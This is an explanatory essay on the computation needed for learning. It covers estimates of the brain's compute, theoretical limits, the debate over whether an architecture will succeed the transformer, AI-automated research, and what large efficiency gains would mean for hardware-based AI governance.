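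Other methods give an even wider spread. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second could do the work of the retina, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Basing the estimate instead on neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The brain's energy use sets an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If one FLOP can do the work of each erasure, a computer would need at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

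Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

### From one second to a lifetime

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain's computation over that time comes to

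10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Carlsmith's main range puts it anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶. The result also depends on which AI model one compares with the brain. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, among the largest estimates published for any model. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, used 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6, which did not yet exist. They assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumed 10²⁸ FLOP for a future system able to do all the research at an AI company.

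| Training compute | Ratio to a brain at 10²² | At 10²⁴ | At 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 10²⁸ (Davidson and Houlden) | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10²⁹ (Davidson and colleagues) | 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The apparent room for improvement grows from 500 times to 100,000 times when the same estimate for the brain, 10²⁴ FLOP, is compared with a larger model. If a company doubled its training compute and kept the same algorithm, the ratio would double. The ratio measures an algorithm's efficiency only if the finished model can do roughly what a person can. Davidson and colleagues assume this for GPT-6 by treating each of its FLOP as being as useful as one in the brain. Nobody knows how to adjust the factor of 500 for Grok 4, which can recall more facts than any person but can't learn a new job as a person does.

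### The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude

In what they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could improve AI by about 13 orders of magnitude. They count training data and post-training as software, along with algorithms. Going from 10²⁹ FLOP to the brain's 10²⁴ accounts for 5 orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 for ways a machine could learn better than a person, which gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

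Six months later, Davidson and Houlden lowered the estimate for the first step to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude and gave a range for each of the further gains.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
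| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication within teams | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,000, or nearly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10¹³, or about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Their new total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they say involves a fair amount of guesswork.

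The largest gain in the table comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain, with 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and one data point per second, or 10⁹ in total. The corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a reducible loss of 1.07, nearly all of it due to lack of data. A model with 290 million parameters could reach the same loss with 7 billion tokens. Training it would take 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50,000 times less than the 6 × 10²³ that the rule C = 6ND gives for the brain. Davidson and Houlden cite a similar result of 4.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30,000 times, but acknowledge that brains may scale differently. If the formula applied to brains, a model with a fifth of GPT-2's parameters could match an adult, which is plainly false. People might still learn much more if they lived for thousands of years, but the scaling law is not a good reason to expect a factor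 of 100,000.

The two gains from better study overlap, because a clear explanation of the right subject is both more relevant and of higher quality. The factor of 3 for relevance comes from studying 24 hours a day instead of 8. This treats the rest of a person's experience as useless for the job, although language models seem to benefit from very broad training text. Davidson and Houlden also mention that good material may take a lot of compute to generate. A fair count would include that compute, just as one for DistilBERT would include the training of BERT.

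The brain's physical constraints include slow signals, an inability to use the same weights in several places, and learning rules that depend only on nearby synapses. Transformers are free of the last two, since they apply the same weights to every token and learn by backpropagation. Yet the first step of the estimate puts them 2 to 6 orders of magnitude behind the brain. Removing these two constraints has evidently not been enough to match the brain, and it may be impossible to remove them and still do whatever the brain does better.

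For differences between people, Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the brain's lifetime computation would add about 30 IQ points. An extra 100 points would then be equivalent to 2^(100/30), or about 10, times the computation. But IQ ranks people against one another, so it's unclear what a score 100 points above the best would mean. Genes that help some people learn faster may also do so by improving the learning algorithm, which the table counts in a separate row. For that row, the evidence that evolution misses good designs includes a nerve that runs down a giraffe's neck and back up. This shows that bad designs can survive, but it doesn't show whether a better algorithm would improve efficiency by a factor of 3 or 30. Better communication helps a team achieve more, which is different from reducing the computation that one learner needs.

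Even gains with separate causes may not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that overlap between separate savings removed about a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The same proportional reduction would bring 14 orders of magnitude down to a little over 9, though there is no particular reason to expect the same overlap here.

In these totals, Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, measured by how much compute today's methods would need to match it. They expect a much smaller possible reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Dividing their 10²⁸ FLOP by 10¹⁶ would leave 10¹² FLOP, which is about what GPT-3 uses to process three tokens and too little to train a human-level system. The figure of 13 orders of magnitude therefore doesn't estimate how little compute a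 machine would need to learn what a person knows.

### Is the brain close to the best possible?

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on machine learning and graphics programming, thinks the gap is small. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimates that a 30-year human "training run" takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and argues that neural networks trained with this much compute already have much of human intelligence, though not all. In his view, brains and neural networks both approximate the same ideal way of learning from evidence, and ability depends mostly on how much computation goes into training. A developer could spend the same compute on a brain-sized model trained on one lifetime of experience, or on a model 100 times smaller trained for far longer. The smaller model would learn more facts but do worse on unfamiliar problems, which is how he describes GPT-4.

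Cannell also offers a hardware explanation for the remaining gap. The brain stores information where it uses it, so it can move about one byte in and out of memory for every FLOP. Graphics chips can do 100 to 1,000 FLOP in the time they take to move one byte. Counting only FLOP would then overstate the size of a network's training.

His argument has two weaknesses. First, much of his evidence that biology is near-optimal concerns energy, such as how little energy cells need to copy DNA, but a machine that wastes no energy can still run a poor algorithm. Second, Grok 4's estimated training compute is 50 times the top of his range for a human lifetime. If computation were nearly all that mattered, Grok 4 should have surpassed people in general ability, but few would claim it did.

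Evolutionary arguments don't settle whether a model much smaller than the brain could do as well. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) suggests that one might, because the genome is so small. But every extra neuron uses energy and adds weight, so natural selection should have favored brains that get as much as possible out of each one.

Steven Byrnes thinks a computer could match the brain with much less hardware than AI companies use today. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The card performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI meeting a less demanding standard would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, over 3,000 times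 as much.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation but uses at most 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and one FLOP for each. He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could implement it directly, without simulating neurons, and might reduce the computation by another factor of 100, though he doesn't derive this number. Old video games show how avoiding exact simulation can save computation. The Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who tried to reproduce its hardware perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC. Rougher programs had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines.

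His case is weaker on memory. He first estimated that an adult stores at most 10 gigabytes, but raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. That exceeds the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, though he kept his conclusion. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also objects that the card reaches its full speed only when it multiplies large, dense matrices, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment.

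Byrnes's 75% is about running a finished AI. For training, he notes that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 20 years is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than the estimate for training Grok 4. A thousand such cards at full speed could do that much arithmetic in about nine days. But training an AI with so little computation would require the brain's learning algorithm or one equally good, and nobody has either. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers may miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with far more computation.

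### Objections to biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks such estimates are misguided. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imagined conversation with Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive by about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and machines use computation so differently that we can't infer much about how much one needs from how much the other needs. In a discussion quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he says a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence on a 286, a 1982 computer chip. Byrnes doubts this because the chip could address only 16 megabytes of memory, probably too little for the knowledge a person relies on.

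The brain has been a reasonable guide to the scale of computation that would produce impressive results, but a poor guide to when AI would reach human level. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used Carlsmith's work to predict that date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the benefits of larger models, and finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up. But her central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

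Smaller animals suggest that some abilities need very little computation. *Portia*, a jumping spider, has a brain a million times smaller than a person's and can plan and carry out hunts lasting up to an hour. In *Headroom for AI development*, John Langford estimates that 100 million numbers and 10⁹ FLOP per second would be enough to represent its brain. Alex, a grey parrot that used a modest vocabulary meaningfully, may have needed 10¹² FLOP per second. Langford admits that the parrot's language was too limited to show that small models could match large ones. The spider may also have inherited much of its skill, in which case its small brain is evidence that using the skill takes little computation, but not that learning it does.

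In chess, a machine needs less computation than a brain does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that a program with a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play far better than any person. Byrnes puts such a network at under 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Science may be a very different kind of task, but nobody knows how much of the brain's computation it needs.

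### The entropy floor

One firm result limits how well any learner can predict. Suppose that an event happens 90% of the time and nothing else helps to predict it. A model that always gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325.

If an event has a probability of 0.9, a model that predicts 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325, which is the entropy. A model that assigns it 0.8 has an average loss of 0.362, and one that assigns it 0.5 has 0.693. In general, the average loss is the entropy plus a penalty for using the wrong probabilities, and the penalty is never negative. For text, the constant E in the scaling law estimates the entropy.

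Even a perfect learner might be unable to reach this floor in practice. A web page might give the product of two 500-digit primes, followed by the primes themselves, smaller one first. The product determines the primes, so they add nothing to the entropy. A predictor with unlimited computation would get every digit of the primes right, but no known method could do so on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Text contains many milder cases, such as the answer to a long calculation. The E that researchers fit to their experiments may therefore be the limit for the kind of model they trained, and the true entropy may be lower. Neither value sets a minimum for data or computation.

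### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff addressed the need for data in 1964 with an ideal method of prediction. It weights every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and predicts that the next digit is 0, and the other is 15 bits long and predicts 1. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

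Solomonoff induction learns from very little data. If a program of K bits can compute the true probabilities, the method's expected total loss above the entropy is at most about K ln 2, however long the text is. Chinchilla's excess loss of 0.16 per token adds up to at least 2.2 × 10¹¹ over its 1.4 trillion training tokens. If the corrected formula gives the right entropy, Solomonoff's method would have a lower expected total loss than Chinchilla on the same text as long as K is below 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits, or 40 gigabytes. But nobody knows the shortest program that describes human writing, and no general method can find it.

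Solomonoff induction is also impossible to carry out exactly. A computer would have to determine which programs eventually produce the data and which run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide such questions in every case. Approximations can get closer to the ideal with more computation, but nobody can tell how far from it they still are. Solomonoff induction shows how little data a learner with unlimited computation would need, but gives no figure for one with limited computation.

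### Levin search

Leonid Levin's search method, from 1973, takes running time into account and does work on a real computer. It applies to problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a model whose loss on a fixed test text is below 2. The method runs all possible programs in turn and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the time. If some program of that length finds and checks an answer in t steps, the search finds one in at most about

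2^ℓ × t steps.

The factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so no other method can be faster by more than a constant factor. But that constant is enormous. For a program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, it is 2^8000, which is about 10^2408. Anyone who already had the best learning program could just run it, but the theorem doesn't give the number of steps, t, that program would take. We would need to know t to work out how much more efficient AI could become.

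### Hard learning problems

Other theorems show that a learner can have enough data and still need far too much computation. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that learning certain logical formulas from examples would be as hard as breaking well-known forms of encryption. A moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify a good rule, but no known method can find one quickly. A year earlier, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had shown that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network of three threshold units, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP, which few mathematicians believe.

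Like the lower bounds for attention, these results are about the hardest cases. Developers can train networks with billions of weights because real text is easier to learn. Proving a useful lower bound would require a mathematical description of what makes text easier to learn than a code, and nobody has one that is good enough.

Without unproven assumptions, mathematicians can prove little more about the minimum computation for learning than that a learner has to read its data. Reading 20 trillion tokens takes at least 2 × 10¹³ operations, and Grok 4's estimated training compute is 25 trillion times as much. No known theorem settles whether a learner could get close to the lower number.

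## The dispute over whether another large gain is coming

No theorem establishes the minimum computation that learning needs, so people who expect a successor to the transformer mostly argue from history. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules. Minsky dismissed backpropagation in 1991, and reviewers rejected a neural-network paper on vision around the time of AlexNet. In 2015, after thousands of training runs, researchers found no clear improvement on the standard LSTM. Each time, the field later changed its main method, so confidence in the transformer may be no more reliable than confidence in its predecessors was.

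### Three changes in sixty years

| Change of main method | Key idea published | Took over | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules to learning | 1958 (perceptron) | around 1990 | about 30 years |
| Kernels and hand-designed features to deep networks | 1989 (convolution with backpropagation) | 2012 | 23 years |
| Recurrent networks to transformers | 2014 (attention) | 2017 to 2020 | 3 to 6 years |

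Three changes between 1956 and 2017 is about one every 20 years. If such changes come at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 39%. But three events are too few to estimate the rate well. Its 95% confidence interval gives chances from 10% to 76%, so the count alone does little to settle the dispute. The rate has probably changed too, because far more people now work on AI, though the easier ideas may already have been found.

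The list also leaves out how long backpropagation has lasted. Researchers have trained neural networks with it since the 1980s, and they kept using it when deep networks and then the transformer arrived. A prediction in 1990 that something better would soon replace it would have been wrong.

Not every new method saved computation. The deep networks that displaced Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition needed less recorded speech for training but more computation. The change from the LSTM to the transformer is the only one with good evidence of the kind of gain in dispute, a large saving in training compute that grows with scale.

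People can be right about a method but wrong by decades about when it will work. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, recalls that in the 1950s the New York Times introduced the perceptron as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see and write. Neural networks did learn to talk and write well, but it took more than half a century.

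### The hardware lottery

Much of the delay in deep networks' success had little to do with algorithms. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. An ordinary processor works through instructions one after another and exchanges data with memory through a single narrow channel, so it is slow at neural networks, which need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once.

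In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers built unusual computers for AI. Several, including the Connection Machine of 1985, suited LISP and Prolog better than neural networks. Others were made for neural networks but had no consumer market to fund improvements. Graphics processors had one, because people bought them for video games. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

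She grants that nobody can rerun history to test whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. AlexNet also needed a large labelled dataset, so chips were not the only thing missing. But the case for a hardware lottery in the 1990s is strong, because AlexNet, the winning method of 2012, consisted largely of ideas that had been passed over in earlier decades.

This history gives some hope to people who expect a large gain, because a better method may already exist but perform badly on present chips. If a new method needed a tenth of the old method's FLOP but ran at 2% of the chip's full speed instead of 40%, it would take twice as long, and most developers would drop it. Something like this may have happened to capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution. According to Hooker, they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly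 on graphics chips and Google's AI chips.

The hardware lottery also makes it harder for a better method to replace current ones. In 2020, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and was worth making only if it would be used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimise for methods that customers already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned to transformers could cause researchers to neglect alternatives such as diffusion language models.

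Diffusion models are a poor example of neglect, however. The blogger Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, counts more than 50 papers on them in 2025 and describes a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that matched a Llama model of the same size. Diffusion models run well on current chips because they also consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. The lottery is a greater obstacle for methods that can't take that form, such as those that activate only a few scattered connections at a time.

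Researchers can also influence which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms and software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Budgets have grown as well. Dubach reports that OpenAI spent at least $500 million on each major training run for the model it released as GPT-4.5. A company with that budget can afford $80 million for a chip, provided someone has first shown, on hardware poorly suited to the method, that the method is worth the money.

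### The case that the large gains are gone

More people have tried to replace the transformer since 2017 than ever tried to replace the LSTM, and the reward is larger. A method that halved the compute for a $500 million training run would save $250 million on its first use. Yet in a survey that Dubach cites, the top ten models on every major benchmark were all transformers. Developers have adopted parts of rival designs, but mostly as additions to a transformer, and most of the measured improvements since 2017 are small.

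In an online debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Paul Christiano gave reasons to expect this. He argued that individual projects often make sudden leaps because many start out doing something badly, but that the best systems in a field seldom leap ahead because their builders have already made the easy improvements. He added that something is easier to improve when people have spent little money on it. In his view, DeepMind's Go programs jumped ahead of their predecessors because a large laboratory entered a field where single programmers had built the best programs, and even then the jump equalled only a few years of ordinary progress. Such leaps should become rarer as companies spend more on AI.

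Evidence from the rest of computer science supports him only in part. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites a study of many families of algorithms over several decades. On large problems, close to half of the families had hardly improved. In about a quarter, efficiency had doubled every one to three years on average, and in another quarter the average doubling time was under a year. So the first good method for a problem is often nearly as efficient as any found later, but sometimes it is far less efficient, and we can't tell from the study which is true of learning.

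The failure of so many rivals to pull ahead also has two possible explanations. Transformers may be close to the best design, or the rivals may all run into the same limit because nearly all of them learn to predict text, by gradient descent, from similar collections. In the second case, a better substitute for attention would gain little, and a large improvement would have to come from changing what the designs share. Fewer people have worked on that, so Christiano's argument applies to it less strongly.

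### Yudkowsky's case for jumps

Yudkowsky thinks that small changes in design often have large effects. In his view, a program with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs does not perform 95% as well as one with all 20. He points out that no earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but have not developed a tenth of the technology needed to reach the Moon.

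His clearest illustration is the nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, 1,000 neutrons will have practically died out after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, they will have grown to about 22 million. The two reactors have almost identical designs, and an engineer who measured only the design would see smooth progress from one to the other.

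Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI has such thresholds. Christiano asked how Yudkowsky's predictions for the next few years differed from his own, and they had trouble finding something to bet on. Yudkowsky also chose famous jumps as his examples, so they can't show how common jumps are.

One of his examples was the transformer's effect on text prediction, and there is now enough evidence to check it. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was modest in small experiments, and it exceeds a factor of 1,000 only when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. The gain was therefore very large, but it came gradually as companies bought more chips. This pace fits Christiano's picture of progress, but one idea still mattered far more than the many small ones.

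### Byrnes and Greenblatt on a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes agrees with Christiano about progress within a paradigm, and with Yudkowsky that a leap is coming. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he treats the history of language models as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that researchers soon get close to the limit of whatever approach they are using. But he expects that language models will never reach human-level ability and that a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, will.

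His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times, that nobody yet understands. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah. He thinks that if one algorithm can do all that, somebody will eventually find it or something like it.

Byrnes concedes that companies rarely take this long to find something so profitable, but he gives examples of late discoveries, such as wheels on suitcases. Similarly, the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, yet its proof may turn out to be short. Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that language models can't, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to far surpass people. He expects quick progress partly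 because the new algorithm would need little compute, so researchers could test changes much faster than with language models.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first. It might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and improving it to the brain's level would take a while. Companies would meanwhile run it on their largest clusters and combine it with language models, which would make the change more gradual. He expects somebody with a far larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one gaming card. A simple core doesn't guarantee fast progress either. He says a 30-page guide could explain a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to develop one.

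Byrnes answers that hardly anyone would notice a half-finished version, because language models can already do everything it would do. He also doubts that adding imitation of human text would help, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, while a language model learns to repeat it.

The history of the transformer supports Greenblatt's view, since attention was a useful addition to recurrent networks three years before it replaced them. Backpropagation is a better precedent for Byrnes, because it was marginal for decades and then became dominant in computer vision within a few years. But that change still took a great deal of engineering, more than a few person-years. Byrnes's figure also depends on an algorithm that nobody has seen, so there is little to check it against.

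### What named researchers predict

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. The news site Transformer quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, had about 20 employees, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion, according to Dubach.

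Sutskever would be wrong if scaling up the present method kept bringing gains as large as before. *Transformer* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Dubach sees such evidence in GPT-4.5, which reached GPT-4's level after a fifth of its training and then improved more slowly. But slower improvement is normal, since by the corrected scaling law five times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by only about a quarter.

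Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." His start-up, AMI Labs, is building on an approach called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). A language model predicts the next token, and many video models predict every pixel. A JEPA compresses its input into a short list of numbers and predicts only the list for the missing part, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that acts, learns from the results and uses the predictions to plan. On command, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before.

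That is a promising result for robots, but it doesn't show that the approach would do better than a language model at language or science. A scaled-up language model with all of a person's abilities would disprove LeCun's claim about scaling. But because he said "just", he could argue that the claim doesn't cover models with added reinforcement learning and tools, which companies already build. A clearer test of his alternative would be whether a JEPA-based system could learn an unfamiliar job with no more practice than a person gets.

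Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't name a successor, but it implies that one must keep improving as computation grows. It also gives a reason to doubt designs based on a theory of how minds work, which may include LeCun's. A successor that depended on built-in human knowledge and kept its lead as computation grew would be evidence against Sutton's argument.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a room of students that he would bet on a new architecture that is "gonna be as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Going by measurements since 2020, such an architecture would be several times more efficient than the transformer in small experiments, and a hundred times or more with large amounts of compute. A single design with a clearly steeper scaling curve than a well-tuned transformer would prove Altman right, but no number of failed candidates could refute him, because he gave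 no deadline, at least in the passage that Dubach quotes.

Dubach thinks Altman is probably right because mathematicians have proved that some of the transformer's worst faults are unavoidable. However, several of these proofs would also apply to a successor, so they give no reason to expect a different architecture to do better. One shows that any calibrated language model (one whose stated probabilities match how often things are true) must sometimes make things up. Another shows that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly.

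### AI systems as the searchers

Past searches depended on how many ideas people could think of and test. AI systems can now do some of this work. AlphaEvolve, a program from Google, uses a language model to propose changes to computer code, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49.

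AlphaEvolve also made one part of the code for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. This reduced the total training time by 1%, which implies that the part had taken up about 5% of it. Speeding up that part alone could therefore not have shortened training by more than about 5%.

Karpathy's AutoResearch, from March 2026, gives an AI agent a training program to improve. The agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result is better and tries again. On Karpathy's carefully tuned program, the agent found about 20 improvements that also worked on larger models. Together they cut 11% from the time needed to match GPT-2, or about 0.6% each. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, let it run overnight on a different model. After 37 experiments, a model with 0.8 billion parameters did better than an earlier one with 1.6 billion. The contrast suggests that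 the size of the gain depends heavily on how much people have already improved the program.

These savings are useful, but they come from running the same learning algorithm faster. AlphaEvolve's improvement makes the chip produce the same numbers sooner, so the model learns exactly as much from each example as before. The gains from such work are also limited. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that engineers could speed up a rough first version of a training program perhaps 20-fold, and one they had already worked on for months perhaps 3-fold. A large speed-up on a fixed program may therefore be due more to how inefficient the program was at the start than to how good the search was.

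Some of AutoResearch's changes do affect how the model learns, but its method favours small changes. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP in a five-minute test. A design that performs worse than existing ones at that scale and better only at 10²⁰ FLOP would fail. An agent could instead fit curves to runs of several sizes, as human researchers do, but each idea would then take much more compute to test.

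### Feedback and its two brakes

Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems could do all the research at an AI company. Better algorithms would make the AI researchers more capable or more numerous, so they would find further improvements sooner. But each improvement would be harder to find than the one before. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

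Suppose the amount of hardware is fixed and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, done at twice the speed, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 59% longer if r is 0.6. Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress that r is probably above 1, but past estimates of efficiency include gains from better data and gains that depended on growing budgets.

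The first reason progress might slow is that past gains may have depended partly on growing compute budgets. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson notes that algorithms might have improved only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r, which in the example above turns acceleration into a slowdown. He says this could very plausibly prevent an explosion of progress from software alone. The dependence on compute matters particularly for large gains, since the largest on record, from the transformer, grew with compute. With fixed hardware, AI researchers could still invent something as good, but they would have less compute to recognise and use it.

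The second brake is what Davidson calls the paradigm tax. An AI system understands transformers well because it has read millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them, but no such literature exists for a method it has just invented. Adding one write-up to the training data would help little, because present models need many varied examples to learn a new idea thoroughly. The system might therefore match human researchers at improving transformers, but fall behind those researchers after it replaces the transformer with something else.

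Davidson expects AI companies to get around this, for example by having AI systems write a lot of varied material about each new method, though that takes compute and time. Companies could also avoid unfamiliar methods, but then they might miss the best ones. He argues that these drawbacks would slow every step by a similar proportion, so progress could still accelerate, and that they would disappear once models learned as efficiently as people.

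This seems plausible for a series of modest changes. The tax is probably higher for a radical change, because less of the existing literature would still apply. AI searchers may therefore do best at the kind of small improvement they have found so far.

### What a large gain would do to the need for hardware

The outcome matters because training a leading model now takes more chips than most organisations could afford. Karpathy paid about $3 an hour for each H100 chip. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, we can calculate how much Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost after gains of different sizes.

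| Gain in training efficiency | FLOP needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | $1.1 billion |
| 10 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 years | $110 million |
| 1,000 times | 5 × 10²³ | 2 weeks | $1.1 million |
| 100,000 times | 5 × 10²¹ | 3.5 hours | $11,000 |

The table leaves out the costs of salaries, data and failed experiments, which would not all shrink in proportion. Even so, a 1,000-fold gain would bring such a training run within the budget of many universities and small companies. Byrnes expects a gain at least this large, and thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence.

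Many proposals for governing AI would stop working well in that case. Eth and Davidson point out that most of them rely on hardware. Some would track who owns large numbers of chips, and others would require safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Fast progress in software would soon make such thresholds outdated. Governments would also have to monitor companies' research and test their most powerful internal models.

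A large gain would not necessarily let small groups catch up with large ones, because groups with more chips can use the better algorithm too. If the gain grows with compute, it favours the large groups. In the invented example of two scaling curves, the new method's gain grows as C^0.167. A company with 10,000 times a university's compute would then get 4.6 times the university's gain, and its lead in effective compute would grow from 10,000-fold to about 46,000-fold, although both could train far better models than before.
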